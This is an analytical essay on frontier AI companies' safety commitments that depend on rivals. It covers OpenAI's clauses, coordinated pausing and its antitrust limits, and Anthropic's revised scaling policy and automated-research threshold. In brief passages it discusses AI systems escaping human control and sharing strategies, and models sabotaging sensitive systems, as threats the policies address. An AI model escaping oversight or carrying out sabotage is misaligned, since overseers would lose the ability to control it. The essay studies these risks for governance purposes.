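OpenAI has since conceded much of this, writing in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position would struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards were weaker.

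Open-weight models are a partial exception, as a defender of the clauses could point out, since anyone can download one and test how easily its safeguards come off. But GovAI expects these models to be relatively hard to switch to, because users need suitable hardware and some technical skill. A rival's model may therefore be easiest to assess when many would-be attackers could not use it.

### The people who cannot switch

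Suppose 100 people want to misuse Larch's model to make a biological weapon, and 80 of them could use the rival's unguarded model instead. The other 20 don't know that the rival's model would help them, or can't get it to work. Even if Larch's filters stop everyone who tries, the 80 still get help from the rival's model. But if Larch removes the filters, the other 20 get help too, which raises the number of people with dangerous help by a quarter, from 80 to 100.

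Whether this is a "meaningful" increase depends on what those people might do. Suppose each person who gets help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack that kills 5,000 people. The 80 then account for 400 expected deaths, which Larch can't prevent, and removing the filters adds 100 more (20 × 1/1,000 × 5,000). Anthropic's note justified relaxing safeguards on the grounds that the extra risk would be small, but an increase that is small relative to a very large risk can still be terrible to cause.

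OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would not help much here. If the rival stops nobody, Larch could weaken its filters until they stopped only one of the 20 and still be more protective than the rival, even though 99 people would get help. Nearly all the protection in OpenAI's clause comes from the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise.

The best reply is that the 20 are probably less dangerous than the 80, because someone who can't find or run a freely available model is unlikely to succeed in a laboratory. If each of the 20 were a tenth as likely to carry out an attack, removing the filters would add 10 expected deaths instead of 100, and the filters' drawbacks would matter more. This reply has some merit, but it doesn't fit well with the purpose of the filters. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about novices with only basic technical training,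 who are also the people most likely to stay with whichever well-known product they already use.

The share who can switch will also change. If the rival's model becomes well known and easy to use, 99 of the 100 might be able to switch, and Larch's filters would stop only one person. A company can't apply OpenAI's test honestly without estimating this share, and an estimate made the week the rival's model came out could be badly out of date a few months later.

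Even the 80 attackers who already have access to a rival's unguarded model might benefit if Larch relaxed its safeguards. Models have different strengths, and someone who uses two together may get further than with either alone. GovAI thinks a second unguarded model would probably help attackers at least a little more.

### Risks without substitution

Substitution hardly matters for accidents. Suppose an unguarded model gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million. A rival with 10 million users would harm about 10 people, and if Larch, with 50 million users, dropped its safeguards too, it would harm about 50 more. GovAI makes this point about bad health advice, suicide and harm to users' mental health. The point is correct but has limited bearing on OpenAI's clause, which covers only very large disasters in the framework's three fields. The objection is stronger against any company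 that extends the clause's reasoning to everyday harms.

Loss of control over an AI system is a more serious problem for OpenAI's clause, because AI self-improvement is one of the fields it covers. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two independent ones have a 1.99% chance that at least one escapes (1 − 0.99²). The rival's model does not make Larch's any safer. GovAI warns that the combined danger could be even greater, because escaped models might exchange code and strategies. Google's decision to leave rivals' models out of its release criteria for AI research fits this reasoning better than OpenAI's clause does.

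### How standards could fall

So far only one company has relaxed its safeguards. GovAI argues that if the whole industry has similar clauses, the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for everyone. Suppose five developers each stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and one of them drops to 50%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the other four could go down to 51% if they judged the added risk too small to matter. If a newcomer then released a model that stopped 10%, they could go down to 11%. Requiring companies to stay above the rival's level prevents them from undercutting one another in turn, which Anthropic's note did not do, but it doesn't protect against the next careless entrant.

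Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose that of the 20 people who can't switch to the rival's model, four would use Larch's product and the rest would be split evenly among four other companies' products. Larch removes its filters, and the number of people with dangerous help rises from 80 to 84, or 5%. The next company compares itself with the new total and finds that it would add 4.8%. Each company can truthfully say that it increased the risk by no more than 5%, but after the fifth has relaxed its safeguards, all 100 people have help. GovAI calls this kind of risk creep the "boiling frog" dynamic and thinks it is plausible, especially if no regulator or other body tracks the total.

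A fixed baseline would prevent this, because each company would have to count the whole rise from 80. OpenAI's High threshold for biology has such a baseline, but the adjustment clause sets no fixed date for measuring the overall risk. Regulation does not clearly provide one either. The EU's code of practice seems to let companies compare their security with that of open models, but GovAI found it less clear whether they may do the same for safeguards against misuse.

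## Proposals to stop because of another developer's model

A rival's dangerous model can also be a reason for a company to take more precautions. Larch, for example, could promise to stop training whenever another developer's model passes Larch's virology threshold. OpenAI made a promise of this general kind in 2018, five years before the first safety frameworks, and in 2023 two researchers proposed an industry-wide scheme.

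### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical condition for stepping aside might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

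OpenAI did not say who would estimate those odds. Its managers would have a reason to put a rival's chances lower than the rival would, for example at 45% rather than 60%. The two companies would also have to agree on the meaning of "value-aligned", which OpenAI did not define.

A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could now enforce part of the promise. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured in October 2025, lets the committee halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee could therefore make OpenAI stop releasing competing models. Assisting a rival would require a contract with that rival, which the memorandum does not give the committee power to sign.

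The promise still seems to stand, though weakly. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* calls the promise "binding". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group that had criticised the original restructuring plan, welcomes the renewed commitment. But it points out that the commitment would bind the company legally only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI had not done. This more cautious reading fits the memorandum better, because OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it approves certain changes, such as a new mission, but not before it changes the Charter.

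In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not mention stepping aside for anyone. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported this as the end of the promise. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June, so the new principles had not simply replaced it.

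Someone could argue that Anthropic already meets the Charter's condition, since it published a safety framework before OpenAI did and expects very powerful systems soon. Consistent with the Charter's wording, OpenAI could dispute Anthropic's values or its chances of success. It could also say that OpenAI is ahead, because the promise applies only if the other project gets close to building AGI first.

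Even if OpenAI kept the promise, AGI might arrive sooner, since the leading project would gain OpenAI's help. In return, the leader could slow down for safety without OpenAI overtaking it. That benefit was larger when few companies were in the race. If five companies are close together and one joins the leader, three others could still overtake it.

### How coordinated pausing would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (GovAI, 2023), proposed a scheme in which nobody has to decide who is winning. It has five steps:

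1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only after it reaches agreed safety thresholds.

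A failed test is an own-model trigger for the company whose model failed it and an external trigger for every other company. Suppose Larch's new model fails a virology test while a rival, Alder, is halfway through training a similar model. Alder stops that training run because it may soon produce the same dangerous ability, but keeps working on its translation software.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In voluntary pausing, no developer has to stop, and the scheme relies on public pressure. In a pausing agreement, developers promise one another to stop under stated conditions. With a mutual auditor, one outside body tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to stop if any model fails. Under pausing requirements, the law obliges developers to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

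They thought the scheme promising but warned of practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law. One practical problem is that tests can give false alarms. Suppose five developers each test two models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each developer responds only to its own tests, it has about a 10% chance of stopping needlessly each year. If any alarm stops all five, the chance rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the scheme is also much less likely to miss a real danger. If all five have models with the same dangerous ability and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it, a developer relying on its own test misses it half the time, while all five tests miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Both effects would be smaller in practice, because developers use similar tests that tend to fail in similar ways.

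The scheme also changes the incentive to report a bad result. If a trigger covers only a developer's own model, Larch falls behind Alder by admitting that its model failed. If Alder has to stop too, Larch has less to lose by admitting it. But a company that has fallen behind would gain from declaring a failure on weak evidence, since that would also stop the leader. Someone other than the failing developer would therefore need to confirm the result, which is an argument for the mutual auditor.

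Notifying rivals is also risky, because if Larch explains which training method produced the dangerous ability, a less careful company may learn how to reproduce it. Larch could report only the kind of ability and the model's approximate size, but Alder would then find it harder to judge which of its own projects were related.

### Why each developer gains by continuing

Suppose Larch and Alder are the only serious competitors and each must decide whether to pause or continue. Each cell in the table lists Larch's payoff first and Alder's second. Higher payoffs are better, and they combine profit with each company's interest in avoiding a disaster.

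| | Alder pauses | Alder continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Larch continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a joint race, worth 1. But if Alder pauses, Larch gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Alder continues, Larch gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So Larch does better by continuing, whether or not Alder pauses. The same is true of Alder, so they race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

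AI companies describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026 leading developers signed a statement saying that strong competitive pressure kept them from slowing down unilaterally, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. Under its policy since February 2026, Anthropic makes certain delays depend on what competitors do, to avoid the worst payoff, which is pausing alone.

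A penalty can change the outcome if a company that cheats is likely to be caught, but even a heavy fine achieves little if the company can hide a training run. Each company gains 1 point more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the other does, so pausing becomes the better choice once the expected penalty is more than 1. With a penalty of 2 and a 90% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 1.8, and continuing alone is worth 2.2, less than the 3 from a joint pause. With a 30% chance, the expected penalty is 0.6, and continuing alone is worth 3.4.

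Verification can help even without fines, because a company that discovers cheating can resume its own work. Suppose the payoffs in the table are monthly and the pause lasts a year. If both companies keep to the pause, each earns 36. If Larch cheats from the start and Alder finds out after two months, Larch earns 18: 4 a month for two months, then 1 a month for ten. Larch gains by cheating from the start only if it can hide the cheating for more than eight months.

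The threat deters cheating less near the end of the pause. A company that cheats only in the twelfth month earns 37, because its rival has no time left to respond. If both companies know the end date, each will expect the other to cheat in the last month, so each has less to lose by cheating in the eleventh. Alaga and Schuett's scheme reduces this problem by ending the pause when developers meet safety thresholds, so nobody knows in advance which month will be the last.

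The dilemma also depends on how much a company gains by continuing alone. If the danger is so great that continuing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, Larch will want to pause as long as it is confident that Alder will too. Reliable information about Alder then matters more than fines. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was even more optimistic in September 2026. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he said developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice. A programmer who likes a coding assistant loses nothing directly when the same model helps a stranger with a virus.

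Companies have begun to let outsiders check some of their work. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Anthropic had committed in September to giving independent evaluators similar access. The two companies had also come close to a deal to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. An evaluator working inside both companies could become the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett described. But a joint pause, like a shared ceiling on capabilities proposed in 2026, would depend on establishing that a company has no other training run under way, which is harder than inspecting a model's safeguards.

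### Whether rivals may agree to pause

An agreement with penalties might persuade Larch and Alder to pause, but it might also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts will hold a pause illegal, without weighing its benefits, if they see it as a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output. If they see it as a restriction that accompanies a legitimate collaboration, they will weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm therefore expects courts to view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" much less favorably than joint safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

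A safety motive does not guarantee that an agreement between competitors will survive an antitrust challenge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. A pause over one identified danger, with a clear exit condition, would be easier to defend than that open-ended ban. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is less confident, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks AI companies should have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence of them.

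In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

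The Free Press Journal reported that Altman said there was no need to wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", meaning public confidence that AI companies would act responsibly. His examples were independent auditors and safety cases, which are written arguments that a training run is safe enough to start. A company can adopt both without consulting its rivals, so his statement does not settle whether rivals may agree to stop training. OpenAI had recently asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*.

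US officials have been more open to sharing safety information than to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from challengers. This worry applies more to rules that burden newcomers than to a pause among the leaders, which would give smaller companies time to catch up. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern.

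Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement that could serve as a model for guidance. In it, both agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement for AI might protect Larch when it warns Alder about a dangerous capability. It might not protect them if they then agreed to stop work, because that is an agreement about the pace of development. Larch would also need to be careful with the warning itself, since it could reveal how capable an unreleased product is.

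Guidance from the agencies also would not stop customers from suing. On 18 September 2026 four consumers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they rely on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They still have to persuade the court that executives who publicly supported the same idea had made an agreement. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by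 late October the parties were arguing over whether SpaceXAI could split off its part of the case and send it to arbitration.

European law raises similar problems. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they collaborated on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. A pause would hold back a danger rather than a safeguard, but it would still limit technical development by agreement. A US waiver would not cover Europe, where companies have "nobody to ask" for one, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

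Voluntary pausing is the safest of Alaga and Schuett's four versions under competition law, provided each company decides independently. Larch could announce that it will stop for two weeks and retest its models whenever a rival reports a dangerous capability, but it would risk the payoff of 0 if Alder carried on. A pausing agreement with penalties would address that risk but is the most vulnerable to an antitrust claim. A mutual auditor would make cheating easier to detect, but the developers would still have agreed to stop together. Any contract to carry out the OpenAI Charter's commitment to "stop competing" with a leading rival would invite the same antitrust scrutiny.

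A legal duty to pause would largely avoid the conflict, because the government would impose the restriction and could punish cheating. Several bipartisan bills in Congress include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. President Trump has rejected the idea of slowing AI development. Even a US law would leave developers abroad free to continue. Altman said OpenAI most clearly needed the government's help with international coordination.

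## Anthropic's policy since February 2026: delays that depend on competitors

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, and instead made several promises to delay that depend on what its competitors are doing. It has revised the wording four times since. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

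### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument, which also keeps Larch and Alder racing in the prisoner's dilemma, was that if one developer stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Kaplan said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", in an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

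Anthropic also doubted that it could build the safeguards its higher safety levels would have required. The most demanding security standard from RAND, a research institute, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. RAND describes that standard as "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would offer such help by the time it was needed, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but said it chose not to because that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

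Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive mattered in February 2026 because Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold for automating research.

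### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The policy lists both for each of its four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
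| AI replaces the rare experts needed to design new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably requires security against state hackers |
| AI with wide access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Argue strongly that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
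| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security research, and test harder for misalignment and jailbreaks | Argue strongly that state hackers, employees up to the chief executive, and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for the industry on AI that could help novices with weapons, and it expects to meet its recommendation there. The two differ widely on automated research, where Anthropic promises to work on security but not to reach the level it recommends. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations if it would be acting alone.

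Two new kinds of document support the plans. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". A Risk Report every three to six months sets out how dangerous the company thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic has met some of the goals. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early.

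Williams and Freund point out that the starting position has reversed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### The promises in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy describes three scenarios in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its automated-research threshold.

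| Scenario | Anthropic's own position | Competitors' position | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one | None will soon develop one | Clear evidence | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has a highly capable model | All who have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Strong evidence | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
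| General upleveling | Its safeguard is significantly weaker than a competitor's | One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

When Anthropic is in the lead, a rival's progress can end the delay. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one that year. It holds the model back and starts work on its safeguards. In March a rival, Alder, unexpectedly announces a similar model. Anthropic can now resume, whether or not its safeguards are ready. It needed clear evidence to start the delay, but only a change in its beliefs to end it. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, because waiting does little harm to a leader and a lot to a company level with its rivals, but it means the delay may end for reasons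 unrelated to safety.

The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every close competitor. If there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence of good safeguards at each, its chance of getting it for all four is about 41% (0.8⁴). One secretive or careless company is enough to remove Anthropic's duty to delay. The 80% figure is probably optimistic, since OpenAI complained in November that it often did not know what standards other laboratories followed.

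General upleveling is the one scenario that doesn't require a highly capable model. If Google built a filter that stopped far more jailbreaks than Anthropic's and cost about the same to run, Anthropic would have to try to match it. Williams and Freund like this promise because it rewards improvement, and they encourage other companies to adopt it. Its reach is limited because companies keep many of their safeguards secret, and because Anthropic has no duty to copy one that would cost it more than it cost the competitor.

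### When a rival is close and careless

Now suppose that a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of Anthropic's highly capable model, and that Alder, a competitor, is two months behind with a similar model and hardly any safeguards. Anthropic does not have the lead that Appendix A requires, because Alder will soon have such a model. Alder's weak safeguards also rule out the scenario in which all competitors have strong ones, and they give Anthropic nothing to copy. Anthropic must still carry out its own plans and report on the risk, but in this case it has not promised to delay.

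If Alder were a year behind, or had excellent safeguards, Anthropic would have to hold back the same model with the same flaw. The duty is therefore hard to predict from Anthropic's test results alone, however good they are, because it also depends on how far along Alder is and how well Alder protects its models.

In 2025, doubt about Claude Opus 4 led Anthropic to add safeguards. Under the current policy, however, its promises to delay do not bind if it cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are, because each promise requires clear or strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Appendix A does not require it to announce its conclusions.

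The promised delays cover only models that speed up AI research. If a model could replace the experts needed to design a new biological weapon but was no use for AI research, Anthropic would still be committed to the protections in its own plan, but neither of the scenarios that involve a delay would apply.

Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. In version 3.1, it clarified that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit. It delayed a training run in November 2026. But this freedom is not a trigger, because no stated finding obliges Anthropic to use it.

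### The automated-research threshold

Because the promised delays apply only to highly capable models, a great deal depends on how Anthropic defines automated research. A company can meet the definition in either of two ways. One is full substitution, meaning that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which three things must hold:

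- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year. Doubling the rate of progress fits two years of growth into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold, not 18-fold. In general, if effective compute normally grows g-fold a year, the threshold is g²-fold growth in a year.

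Doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in an informal poll, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. People may well overrate their own productivity, but even if researchers really do some tasks 12 times as fast, they can still have to wait for experiments to finish.

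METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. If benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the central estimate corresponds to 65-fold growth a year (9^1.9) and the interval to between 27-fold and 470-fold. The 81-fold threshold lies well inside that range, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

### How the wording changed

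Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which capabilities improved or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning and added full substitution as an alternative. Anthropic would compare the pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research.

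Anthropic corrected a flaw in that comparison in version 3.4. If ideas became harder to find, effective compute might grow only 3-fold a year without AI's help but stay at the usual 9-fold with it. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI would have doubled the pace relative to a world without it, yet progress would be no faster than before. Version 3.4 therefore also requires double the *fastest* pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If that pace was 9-fold a year, the threshold is again 81-fold. Anthropic also changed the wording about a trend that "could lead to" greater acceleration to one that "seems likely" to.

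Anthropic's reason was that AI might only continue to offset the slowdown, in which case there would be no reason to expect runaway progress. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. But the change made the threshold harder to reach when the company was already close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, had already crossed the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

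### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic declared on 10 November, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In a system card published a day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

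Basing the decision on forecasts makes this trigger faster, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research behind them is over. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. In its August Risk Report, it had put the acceleration at less than double. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the unredacted version, though according to Zinner most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. By November opinion had shifted, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

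Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains that figure in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

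The declaration's effect on Appendix A is unclear. The appendix refers to a highly capable *model*, while dramatic acceleration is a trend across many models, and the prospectus does not name the future models involved. If they count as models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", the company has met its half of the conditions for the scenario in which it is in the lead. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can work as an AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic could reasonably conclude that this evidence is lacking and that Appendix A does not oblige it to delay.

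### Going ahead on grounds of marginal risk

Anthropic may still release a model when it thinks AI poses a high risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little. If it does, its Risk Report has to cover four further matters:

1. How its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors.
2. How far that comparison influenced its assessment of the risk.
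3. What benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or making them more capable.
4. What it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. When the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report too.

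This is more demanding than Anthropic's 2024 note, which asked for an acknowledgement and some lobbying but no such approval. OpenAI's clause is stricter in another way, because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has no such rule, although its promise to keep ASL-3 protections sets a minimum level of protection against weapons risks, whatever rivals do. The extra steps also depend on Anthropic's own judgements. Executives who honestly believed that industry-wide risk was moderate, or that the comparison with rivals had played only a minor role, would not need the Board's approval. The policy still requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

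### The dispute over the dropped pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, disagreed with his critics less than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not going to keep its promise and was right to say so in advance. Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives of pausing and falling behind or keeping the promise and invoking its escape clause. The argument is mostly about what Anthropic had promised and whether anything as useful has replaced the promise.

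Karnofsky describes the old pledges as "implied unilateral commitments". Mowshowitz thinks this understates them. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who told a critic of the original policy that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also cites Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Williams and Freund reply that the escape clause had made every commitment conditional in principle, though they fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the commitments were unconditional. They are right about the clause in the policy from October 2024, but the 2023 version made an exception only for an extreme emergency, so people who relied on it had good reason to think that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors did not. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee also quoted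 by Mowshowitz, concedes that the company and many of its staff made the commitments look more ironclad than they should have.

Mowshowitz summarises Karnofsky as arguing against binding commitments on the grounds that nobody knows enough to choose them well years in advance. He replies that anyone who wants to avoid a commitment could say this. Karnofsky's argument works well against fixed lists of tests and safeguards, several of which Anthropic had already had to drop. It works less well against the duty to pause, because Anthropic could have kept that duty without specifying how to show that a model was safe.

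Another reason Karnofsky gives for dropping the duty to pause is that he doesn't think a pause by Anthropic alone would do enough good. According to Mowshowitz, he would not have the company slow down merely because it could not stop thieves from taking the weights of a model that dramatically accelerated research. If a careless rival is two months behind, the delay itself does achieve very little. But Williams and Freund think a pause would also be a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously and might push governments to act, whereas a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified a release would not cause the same alarm. This benefit depends partly on whether governments would respond, and Karnofsky was pessimistic about that. Even so, Williams and Freund worried less than other critics about losing the pledge, because they had never thought Anthropic likely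 to pause.

Anthropic and Mowshowitz also disagree about how well nonbinding goals work. Anthropic hopes that ambitious but achievable public targets will push its staff to meet them. Mowshowitz objects that the old commitments worked because people would be angry if Anthropic broke them, and that missing an aspiration is much less embarrassing. Events since February give the new approach some support. Anthropic finished its jailbreak-finding system early, and it declared that it had met the automated-research threshold, which under the old policy could have forced it to pause. A company is more willing to admit crossing a line when the admission has milder consequences. For the same reason, neither event is much evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a long and expensive delay. Mowshowitz doubts that it would, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it does.

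Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without becoming more transparent in return. Mowshowitz expected it to encourage companies that wanted to press ahead. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges. Anthropic is not solely responsible for this, because Google had already warned in February 2025 that its own protocols might depend on what others did.

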